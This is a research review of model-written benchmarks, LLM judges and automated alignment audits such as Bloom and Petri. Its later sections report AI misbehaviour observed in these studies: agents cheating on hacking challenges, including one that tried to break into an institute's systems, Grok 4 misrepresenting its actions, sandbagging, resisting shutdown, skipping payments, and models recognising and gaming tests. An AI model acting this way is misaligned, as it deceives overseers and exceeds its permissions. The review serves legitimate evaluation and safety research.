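Models do much worse when they have to condense a long, expensive benchmark into a short one. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 16 hours each to build a substitute for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks, and another for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. The agents could see how seven models had done on the original and could revise their questions and grading methods as often as they liked. The researchers then tested those seven models, and three that the agents hadn't seen, on the substitutes.

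The table shows how often the substitute put a pair of models in the same order as the original benchmark.

| Agent that built the test | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44% | 43% |

The ten substitutes averaged 53%, and five did worse than chance. Even the best result is weak evidence of skill, because a random ordering of ten models would do at least as well about 8% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's substitute for SWE-bench correctly ordered 70% of the pairs among the seven models it had been built on, but only 14% of the pairs that included a new model.

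The task was unusually hard because the original benchmarks test long sequences of actions, while the substitutes relied on answers to about 50 prompts. The ten models may also have had similar scores on the originals, which would make their order difficult to reproduce. Still, an evaluator who wants to replace an expensive benchmark with a model-written one should test the replacement on models that were not used to design it.

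### Bloom

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, writes whole situations for the target model to act in. Its four stages are understanding, ideation, rollout and judgment. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out secret sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when asked to judge neutrally.

Nobody knows how often a model really behaves in these ways, so the researchers tested whether Bloom could detect a difference they had created themselves. They instructed Claude models to behave oddly, for instance to flatter the user or become increasingly cheerful, and hid these instructions from the auditor and the judge. For each of ten such quirks, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated the experiment three times.

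Bloom clearly separated the two models for nine of the ten quirks, even without example conversations. The exception was self-promotion, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

This was a fairly easy test because the researchers used the same description to instruct the altered model and to tell Bloom what to look for. The scenarios were therefore bound to suit the quirk. A tendency that a model picks up in training may be rarer and may appear in situations nobody thought to describe.

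To check the judge, the researchers hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of the 11 judges, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. Both had an advantage because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompts to correct mistakes these two models made. The sample is also small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus and 0.56 to 0.87 for Sonnet, so the order of the two could be due to chance.

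In a few cases, Opus gave a low score where the person gave a high one, or the reverse. The researchers found no common cause, though some of these transcripts were full of technical jargon and in others the behaviour was open to interpretation. The researchers advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a mathematical solution is right, because the judge may not be able to tell.

### How the choice of writer changes the result

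The model that writes the scenarios can influence what a test measures. Gupta and colleagues had four models write questions in batches of 100 to test for political bias, and used another model to classify the questions. GPT-5's questions were almost all politically neutral. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a strong Democratic slant than the others did, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy.

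These differences could change the result for the model being tested. For example, a chatbot that tends to agree with whatever view a question implies might look left-leaning on Grok 4's questions, right-leaning on Kimi K2's and neutral on GPT-5's.

The questions also depended on how the writing model was set up. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote mostly neutral policy questions when it had access to web search and the two American parties' websites, and more charged questions on both sides when it was given one example question from each. The effect of reasoning is less clear. The main text of the Bloom report states that reasoning had no meaningful effect on the scenarios, but the appendix describes an almost perfect political balance when the researchers switched it off.

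The auditor can change the results even when the scenarios stay the same. The researchers had four auditor models run the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, always with Opus 4.1 as the judge. For the quirk of growing more cheerful, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one with most auditors, but only 1 point higher with GPT-5. An evaluator using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model hardly had the quirk.

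A ranking of several targets may be more stable than their individual scores. Gupta and colleagues tested four Claude models for favouring themselves and measured how well the rankings agreed under different settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example conversations, 0.63 when they varied conversation length, and only 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every version, but the order of the other three changed considerably. Bloom scores are therefore comparable only when the writer, auditor, judge and settings are the same.

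### Can a model test what it can't do itself?

A test written by a model may leave out whatever that model can't imagine, answer or grade. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found direct evidence that models avoid what they can't answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba, which is spoken in Zambia, for translation into English. The models wrote easier texts when they also had to supply a translation than when they wrote only the text. The error score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while the score for Claude's fell only from 4.07 to 3.89.

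Each model also did better on its own texts than on those of the other two. When a separate program scored the translations, this advantage averaged 0.09 to 0.24 places in a ranking of three. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. Part of this larger advantage came from the judge's preference for its own translations, but the separate program's results show that writing the test gave an advantage too.

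Xu and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to repetitive writing in languages that the models know poorly. Phrases repeated over and over in 22% of Gemini's texts, and Gemini translated such texts better than its rivals did. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the advantage for all three models. The advantage was generally smaller when models wrote in English, but on chatbot requests GPT-4.1's was nearly the same in English (0.21 places) as in Bemba (0.22).

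*Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally did better on tests they had written, across seven models and two tasks. The *BenchBench* results are more mixed. On the English computer-science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions by their own family than on other questions, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own. Models don't always do better on their own questions, but it is still sensible to leave those questions out when ranking them.

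Automatic filters can bring the same limit back. In *BenchBench*, the filters removed 4% of the questions that the writers had marked easiest and 20% of those marked hardest. Hard questions probably contain more mistakes. But the judge that looked for mistakes could see a sample of other models' answers, so it may have rejected some correct questions because those models had got them wrong.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *SPM-Bench* (2026) is a model-written test of doctoral-level knowledge about scanning probe microscopes, which image surfaces at very fine scales. Four models from different companies gave 200 of its questions an average rating of 4.08 out of 5, which the paper presents as strong evidence of near-expert quality. The rating doesn't establish near-expert quality without a comparison with experts, because all four models could share the same misunderstanding.

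One way around the problem is to give the model source documents. A model that has read a technical manual can ask about details it couldn't have recalled, and the target must answer without the manual. Majurski and Matuszek (2025) compared such questions with human-written ones in *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. According to *SHELF* (2026), they showed that document-based tests can reproduce the model rankings from human-written benchmarks. *YourBench* reports similar success in replicating MMLU from documents.

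Gill and colleagues also gave the writer a document, yet the CondaQA ranking changed. One difference may be that the tested models could read the same passage, so it gave the writer no information that they lacked. Documents probably help most when the tested models can't see them.

Another solution is to compute the answers. *InfoSynth* (2026) runs code to check the programming problems a model has written, so whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. This works only if the checks are sound. A model that gets its own problem wrong could write a wrong solution and a test that accepts it. Exact matching has the same weakness when the question writer supplies the answer key. Software graded about 78% of the answers in *BenchBench*, but it compared them with answers the question writers had provided.

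*Ask-E* (2026) uses other models to check whether a question has the right difficulty. The model that writes the question succeeds if one solver model gets it right and another gets it wrong. Neither solver has to be more capable than the writer, so the method could work when no stronger model is available. But it measures difficulty only for those two solvers, so it can't show whether a question would challenge a model more capable than both.

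Expert review can catch mistakes that models share. In *Can students identify AI?*, people reviewed and edited AI-written questions before using them in a medical exam at Saarland University in Germany. The questions were about as difficult as those from the national licensing exam, and students considered them equally relevant to the curriculum. But reviewers can't always tell how hard a question will be for a model. The researchers who preferred GPT-4 Turbo's versions of the reading tests were often choosing the easier ones, so questions still need to be tested on models as well as reviewed by experts.

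Checking a model's questions also does not add the ones it left out. In the Advanced AI Risk dataset, a simple classifier separated human-written questions from model-written ones with 99% accuracy, using a numerical representation of their meaning. After the 2024 researchers steered a newer model towards the topics of the human-written questions, the classifier was still right 70% of the time. An evaluator who wants to cover a behaviour broadly should therefore collect scenarios from people as well as from several models.

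## Scoring long conversations and agent records

A scenario test such as Bloom produces a transcript, which is harder to judge than a single answer. To find a fault, the judge may have to compare two distant turns, such as a request near the start and an order placed at the end. An early mistake may not matter if the model corrects it later. The judge also has to reduce dozens or even thousands of events to one or a few scores.

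### A fault that shows only across turns

Suppose a florist's chatbot takes orders. This table describes an invented conversation and gives the order on the shop's system after each turn.

| Turn | What happens | Order on the system |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The customer wants lilies sent to a friend on Friday. The chatbot adds them. | Lilies, Friday |
| 2 | The customer remembers that the friend has a cat, and lilies are poisonous to cats. The chatbot changes the order to roses. | Roses, Friday |
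| 3 | The customer asks for Saturday instead. The chatbot replies that the flowers will come on Sunday. | Roses, Sunday |
| 4 | The customer points out the mistake. The chatbot apologises, starts the order again and replies that delivery is now on Saturday. | Lilies, Saturday |
| 5 | The customer asks the chatbot to place the order. It does so and thanks the customer. | Lilies, Saturday (placed) |

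A judge that scores each turn separately would probably fail turn 3 and pass the other four, for a score of 80%. It would catch the mistake the chatbot corrected and miss the one that could kill the cat. Even if the judge could see the order at turn 4, it would have no reason to object to lilies without knowing about turn 2.

A judge that reads the whole transcript has all the evidence, but a single score may not show what the judge noticed. A 7 out of 10 could mean that the judge missed the lilies, or that it noticed them and gave the chatbot credit for its apology.

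The third method is to give the judge the whole transcript and ask separate questions:

- Do the flowers match the customer's last choice? No.
- Does the delivery day match? Yes.
- Did the chatbot wait for the customer's go-ahead? Yes.
- Did it correct the mistake that the customer pointed out? Yes.

This shows exactly what went wrong. But averaging the answers would give 75%, which is close to the per-turn score, so the evaluator also needs a rule that the wrong flowers fail the conversation regardless of the other answers. The method also misses any fault that nobody thought to ask about.

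### An ordering agent and its judge

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a commercial agent with faults of this kind. It takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it. The agent was in real use, but software generated the test conversations from 34 kinds of scenario. The conversations were for a Singapore coffee brand, half in English and half in Mandarin, and each had five to nine customer turns.

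A judge gave each conversation three pass-or-fail grades, for whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate rule, the *gate*, decided whether the whole conversation failed.

For comparison, an analyst read the conversations in full, including the agent's tool calls, and recorded a pattern only if the same fault recurred. In the first 31 conversations of one batch, the analyst found nine patterns, and the automatic system had captured two of them (22%). With so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. Over the full batch of 100 conversations, the analyst confirmed 23 defects, but the gate didn't fail any of the conversations.

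The paper credits the gate with capturing the two patterns, but the 100 conversations include the first 31, and the gate failed none of them. The two captures presumably came from a separate list of low scores the system kept. The title's "one in five" is a rough running estimate of 18%, pooled over several batches.

A third batch had a more elaborate review, in which a verifier tried to refute each of 147 suspected faults and confirmed 85. Zhang and colleagues describe the verifier as "prompted", which suggests that a model did part of the work.

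Zhang and colleagues give three causes for the missed defects:

- **The unit judged.** The judge scored replies turn by turn, while the evidence often lay in the relation between turns. In one scenario, the customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the basket and then asks to confirm the order anyway. To notice the danger, the judge has to compare the allergy with what is already in the basket.
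- **The rubric's vocabulary.** Of the 30 fault patterns found across all batches, 15 concerned the state of the order, the confirmation rules, recovery from problems or safety. The rubric had no category for any of these.
- **The pass rule.** The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed check. A low score from the judge had no effect on it.

The judge's notes show how much the last two causes mattered. The judge had often noticed the defect, but the scoring discarded this information. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the confirmation step or the basket, and the system filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the 125 conversations failed the gate.

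This also weakens the paper's claim that the judge performs worst on faults that span several turns. The claim is based on informal ratings such as "low" and "very low", but most of the notes were about such faults.

It is less clear how many of the notes were correct. In a separate check, two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a combined 16 conversations, or 20%. The judge had written notes on 57% of its set. If the two sets are similar, most of the notes were either false alarms or about defects that both people missed. Making every note fail the gate would then have reduced missed defects but given someone many more failures to check.

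Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories, showing the judge how the basket changes between turns and letting serious faults fail the conversation. They haven't tested these changes. Their results come from one agent and one judge, on scenarios with many cross-turn faults, so the judge could catch a larger share of faults with real customers. But no statistical correction can work when the gate reports no failures.

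### Good conversation and finished tasks

An agent can also converse well without doing what the user asked. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations. Each began with a deliberately vague request, such as asking when "a big game" was on, followed by two follow-up requests from a simulated user. The agent had to ask for missing details and find the answer with software tools.

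A judge model, gpt-oss, decided separately for each request whether the agent had fully met the user's need. It also scored each conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for the five qualities. The second kappa includes partial credit for near misses, which normally raises the value, so the judge was probably even less reliable on quality than the difference between the two kappas suggests.

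The two measures ranked the nine models very differently, with a rank correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall quality score, 0.817, but met the user's need on 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, 69.6%, and a quality score of 0.809. The rankings differ partly because the quality score rewards economy, and GPT-5.4-mini used its tools less than any other model. In one conversation, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 for quality but failed all three requests.

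Gholami and colleagues scored each request separately and showed the judge only the tool results for that request, so an agent that reused a fact it had looked up earlier could seem to have invented it. All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request, and by the second follow-up their success rates were 2 to 16 points lower. The researchers acknowledge that the missing evidence may account for some of this decline, but they didn't measure how much.

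A quality score can hide factual errors too. *Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learned when to ask a question before correcting health misinformation. Mistral Large judged how well its corrections suited the user, how clear the evidence was and whether the advice was practical. On one set of health claims, a version based on a Gemma model scored 0.74 for quality, with a factual error rate of 0.14. The same model scored 0.73, with an error rate of 0.01, when it always asked a fixed set of questions first. An evaluator who looked only at the quality score would choose the system with far more errors. Human annotators rated whether the simulated users stayed in character, which doesn't test the judge's scores.

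### Events that people find hard to count

Some features of a conversation are difficult for people to score too. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three trained annotators on 242 customer-service calls handled by voice agents. One measure was the number of turns an agent needed to recover after mishearing the customer. The scorer has to find where the error started and decide at which turn the agent corrected it.

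In one group of telecom calls, the annotators counted an average of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns per recovery. The published ratios between human and judge scores imply averages of about 0.2 for GPT-4.1 and 0.6 for GPT-5. Both are clearly wrong, because a recovery by definition takes at least one turn, but the annotators differed so much that it's hard to know which of them the judges should have matched. On retail calls, three of the six judge averages were within the range of the annotators' averages.

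The judges had a different problem with irreversible actions, such as changing a customer's phone plan. On telecom calls, all three annotators gave the agents high safety scores, from 0.79 to 1.00, while both judges averaged about 0.2. Singh and colleagues suspect that the rubric caused this gap. Transferring a risky request to a human is often the safe choice, but the judges sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the task. A clearer rule might remove much of the gap, whereas the recovery counts first need a definition that people can apply consistently.

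The human scores also have flaws. One annotator's retail scores were identical for all three versions of the agent, and some scores for "recall", which normally falls between 0 and 1, were above 1. Singh and colleagues also compared averages over groups of calls, which can agree even when the scores for individual calls don't.

Such differences between measures seem to be common. Singh and colleagues cite a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. An evaluator therefore needs to check the judge's scores for each quality separately.

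Reviewing a call by hand took 24 to 36 minutes, so one person working six hours a day would need 16 to 24 days for all 242.

### How two government institutes review transcripts

Government evaluators use judges mainly to check whether a test result means what it seems to. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking challenges by agents based on nine models. Many transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Evaluators who looked only at the pass rate would have counted these attempts as failures of ability.

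The opposite error happens when a model passes by cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines this as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is set up. For example, a model might find the solution online. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three models review each transcript. Their prompt contains:

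- a rubric with the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category for new ones;
- the full transcript, including tool calls and their results;
- the original score and the intended solution.

Each reviewer model lists any cheating it finds, with a reason, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a case if the average confidence is at least 5.

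Hamin and Edelman of CAISI report that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of the transcripts from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software flaws, the figure was at least 4.8%, because some agents simply crashed the server. Spot checks would easily miss cheating as rare as Cybench's, since at a rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 100 transcripts has only a 26% chance of including any.

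CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers that flag too much, then reading the flagged cases and tightening the rubric. Removing false alarms is easier than finding cases that no reviewer flagged. CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable when they had the intended solution, because without it they had been mistaking legitimate solutions for shortcuts.

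UK AISI uses a judge to label both whole transcripts and single actions. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating on hacking challenges tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one case, a faulty setup had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time, so asking them was no substitute for reviewing the transcripts.

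UK AISI estimated how often its judge misses cheating by running it on examples that people had found. The estimate is probably too low, since the examples leave out any cheating too subtle for people to notice. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds and still has people review transcripts for every capability result it publishes.

### Designing and validating a reviewer

The two institutes and several other organisations set out a common method in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. Dubois and colleagues call an automated reviewer a *scanner*, whether it is a language model or a simple keyword search. Their steps are:

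1. Decide what the analysis is for, such as checking whether an evaluation worked.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some of them, including failures and suspiciously quick successes.
4. Turn the general question into signs that a scanner can look for.
5. Build the scanner. Choose whether it will judge messages, sections or whole transcripts, define every category with examples, and have it cite the relevant passage and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict.
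6. Validate it against human labels on a sample that includes every category and some transcripts where it found nothing. The people labelling shouldn't see the scanner's verdicts.
7. Use the results, either to act on single cases or for statistical analysis.

The researchers' refusal scanner for hacking challenges reads whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later. Initially, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so they had to mark the end of the transcript more clearly.

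The scanner's verdicts on four degrees of refusal matched a researcher's labels 99% of the time across 400 transcripts. The paper credits this result to GPT-5 in one sentence and to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. The researchers refined a definition after seeing the results, then reran the scanner on the same labelled transcripts. A fresh sample would have been a better test of the final version.

Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used scanners for the harder job of finding faults in the tests themselves. Five people graded transcripts for four kinds of flaw. The table shows the share of flawed transcripts each scanner flagged and the share of sound ones it flagged by mistake.

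| Flaw | GPT-5.4: found | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: found | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent can see the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| The answer format is unclear | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| The agent can guess the answer | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Tools don't work | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

Broken tools were rare, so even GPT-5.4's modest false-alarm rate produced many wrong flags. Its published scores imply that only about one in six of its broken-tool flags was right. Many commands fail in a normal run, and the scanner often couldn't distinguish broken tools from failures that were part of the test. On CORE-Bench, for instance, agents are supposed to install missing software themselves.

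A scanner could have a high kappa and still miss most of the flaws. GPT-5.4 had a weighted kappa of 0.74 for unclear answer formats but found only a quarter of them. People and scanners graded severity from 0 to 3, and only grades of 2 or above counted as flags. The low detection rate probably came from flaws that people graded 2 and GPT-5.4 graded 1. Weighted kappa treats these as small disagreements, but each one counted as a missed flaw.

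The scanners were still useful for finding places to look. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to run a program and read the labels off the resulting graph, but it found them in the program's code. Mohl and colleagues report that people would have had trouble finding some of the flaws without help, and recommend that people check whatever the scanners flag.

The human grades in this test aren't independent of the scanners, because the graders could see the scanners' output. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. In that study, two judges and human annotators scored agents for fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. The judges had no option to mark a run as impossible to assess, and the annotators could consult the judges' verdicts. Seeing a verdict first can draw a person towards it, which would make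 a judge look more accurate than it is.

### Runs too long to read

Some agent runs are now so long that nobody can read them in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a machine-learning research project and had to write a paper about it. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and that work accounted for 89% of the tokens.

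Transect, a tool from UK AISI, uses judges to divide such a run into phases and label the activity in each. It puts the labels on a timeline with recorded events, such as messages from the human operator, and links each label to the turns it describes. For the research project, the timeline showed mostly routine operations and writing, with little sign of a sustained effort to come up with hypotheses, a pattern the finished paper alone might not have revealed.

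The tool can also repeat the labelling or compare several judges, but Pilditch and colleagues note that confirming the labels usually takes an expert's judgement. The expert can follow the links straight to the relevant turns, but there won't be a link to an event that every judge overlooked.

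## Automated audits of new models in practice

AI developers now use language models to probe each new model for bad behaviour before release. Petri, which Anthropic published as free software in October 2025, runs such audits from start to finish. Bloom measures one chosen behaviour, while Petri looks for dozens at once. It works like this:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, usually a short paragraph describing a situation to explore. One built-in seed tells the auditor to play a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans.
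2. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's standing instructions and invents the user and any tools.
3. The target replies or tries to use a tool, and the auditor makes up the result. By default this continues for up to 30 turns. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 38 *dimensions*, such as flattery, deception and awareness of being in a test. It explains each score and cites the relevant messages.
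5. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most worrying ones.

Anthropic estimates that testing a new idea takes only minutes of a researcher's time. A run of all the built-in seeds typically takes a few hours, according to the current manual, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

The judge also scores the audit itself. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* lists scores for whether the auditor set up a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop and how plausible it was. Without these scores, a target could look perfectly honest just because the auditor never gave it a reason to lie.

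Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models that went through the same audit. They don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the auditor can keep trying until the target misbehaves, and the average depends on which seeds the researchers chose.

### From the pilot to version 3.0

In the October 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Average scores for overall misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale of 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, slightly below GPT-5. But Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made the comparison harder to interpret.

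Some models in the pilot tried to expose wrongdoing they found in a fictional company's files. Anthropic had already described this behaviour in an earlier system card, but with Petri the researchers could change one detail of the scenario at a time. Models tried to expose the company less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when its leaders weren't involved. Some even reported harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

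Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds and two measures to make audits look less like tests. Researchers rewrote the old seeds with more concrete detail, and a realism filter checked each of the auditor's moves and sent back any that seemed implausible for revision. Together, the two measures reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. The filter is off by default in the current version of Petri.

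As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave came later and among more routine material, so some targets missed them. A better score may therefore mean that the target did not notice the opportunity.

Reading transcripts also revealed that Grok 4 often did things nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. The scores had shown only that it deceived users unusually often.

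Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. It separated the auditor from the target, so that researchers can adjust each on its own, and added Bloom. A new add-on, Dish, runs the target inside the software that developers use in real deployments. At the same time, Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic said that independence from any AI developer would help others see Petri's results as neutral and credible.

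### Audits in system cards

A *system card* is a developer's published report on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model, of which Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. Its alignment assessment relies heavily on an in-house audit that resembles Petri but is much larger. Two auditors each worked through about 1,450 mostly handwritten scenarios, producing about 2,900 audits for each model. In some scenarios, the target could use a real computer isolated from other systems, and 86 scenarios began with real sessions from inside Anthropic.

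Anthropic's own models served as the auditors, the judge and the target. One auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to help with any request, and the other was Mythos 5 itself. Claude Mythos Preview judged all the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Mythos 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, the judge. That ranking may be accurate, but self-preference by the judge would also produce it.

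Anthropic reports that the two auditors generally agreed and that switching between them never reversed a significant difference between models. This is useful evidence about the auditors, but not about the judge, which was the same for both.

The card is vague about human checking. Across the whole alignment assessment, experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts and spent over a hundred hours. If they had spent 100 hours only on reading 1,000 transcripts, they would have had six minutes for each. The section on the audit doesn't report how often people agreed with the judge or estimate how much bad behaviour the judge missed.

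Anthropic gives more detail about a smaller check for *sandbagging*, deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities. Mythos Preview graded 2,440 transcripts, and a researcher reviewed its output for the nine that scored above a low threshold and found no serious cases. But the card mentions no human check of the other 2,431. If the grader had missed signs of sandbagging in 1% of those, there would be about 24 more cases, compared with the nine it flagged. If someone had read 300 of the unflagged transcripts at random and found no signs of sandbagging, that would have shown with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1%.

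Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a draft of the alignment section against the company's internal discussions. The model rated the section as fair but misidentified itself as the model being assessed. Anthropic considered the review reasonable but slightly more positive than the model's own list of concerns seemed to justify.

Anthropic features audit scores prominently when it presents a model. It cited the result for Mythos 5 in the model's launch announcement. In July 2026, it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the audit, and in September it reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1.

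The Mythos 5 card also includes a comparison with other companies' models, which Meridian Labs and UK AISI ran with Petri 3.0. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, ran 173 seed scenarios, and judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored each transcript. The 173 scenarios are about an eighth of the 1,450 in Anthropic's own audit, though Anthropic describes them as about a quarter. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best result on nearly all of the six measures. Averaging scores from three companies' judges is a clear improvement on using a single judge from the developer, but this comparison used only simulated users and tools.

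### When the target recognises a test

A judge can only score what the target did in the audit. Suppose a chatbot helps with fraud in 10% of real conversations of a certain kind, but in only 2% of conversations it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's conversations as tests, it will help with fraud in 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% of them. A perfect judge would report 3.6%, and people who graded the same transcripts would confirm it. Human labels can correct a judge's grading errors, but not the gap between 3.6% in the audit and 10% in real conversations.

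Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, so an audit can overstate a risk as well as understate it. The research company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business, and the model reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real.

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure because a target may recognise a test without mentioning it. When UK AISI tested Mythos 5 for sabotage of safety research, with no misbehaviour already written into the conversation, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. But when the institute showed the model pairs of real transcripts and simulated copies and asked which was which, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. UK AISI concluded it couldn't be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use.

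Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a score in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They show a judge one audit transcript and one from real use and ask which is real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit transcript as the real one. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be 50%.

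In March 2026, Kissane and colleagues used it to test whether real materials make audits more convincing. The auditor usually has to invent the target's instructions, tools and program code. The researchers gave the auditor a library of real ones and ran 50 audits. In each, the target had to fix a program that could never pass its tests, and it wasn't allowed to change the tests. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

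The gain might be smaller in other settings, since the library contained code that matched the scenarios, but the rate fell only slightly with less relevant code. The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the tests. This finding is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of this behaviour, but it covers only one model and five scenarios.

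The library of real materials helped little in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate was close to zero with the library alone, 15.0% with a rewritten seed, and 19.3% with both. Some situations look like tests however well the auditor simulates them. When Sonnet 4.5 compared real conversations with one another, it was more likely to take the harmful ones for tests. A low win rate can therefore result from a model's tendency to take unusual requests for tests, as well as from flaws in the audit.

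### Repeated criticism and real coding software

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make each of the auditor's moves more realistic. Before the auditor sends a message or a tool result, a second copy of the target criticises the draft and explains what would make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and a copy of the target picks the more realistic version. The main experiment started with four drafts at every turn, put each through two rounds of criticism, and then compared the results in pairs until one remained.

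The researchers also tested Dish, which runs the target inside a real coding program such as Claude Code while the auditor still controls the user messages and tool outputs. The table shows realism win rates, as judged by the target model.

| Target | All scenarios: ordinary Petri | All scenarios: repeated criticism | Coding scenarios: ordinary Petri | Coding scenarios: Dish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
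| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In the coding scenarios, every target mistook audits for real use most often when Dish was combined with repeated criticism, but still less than half of the time. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 9%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model tested separately, mistook audits for real use more than half of the time, and it did so even with ordinary Petri. These rates aren't comparable with the 32.8% in the March study, which used different scenarios and a different judge.

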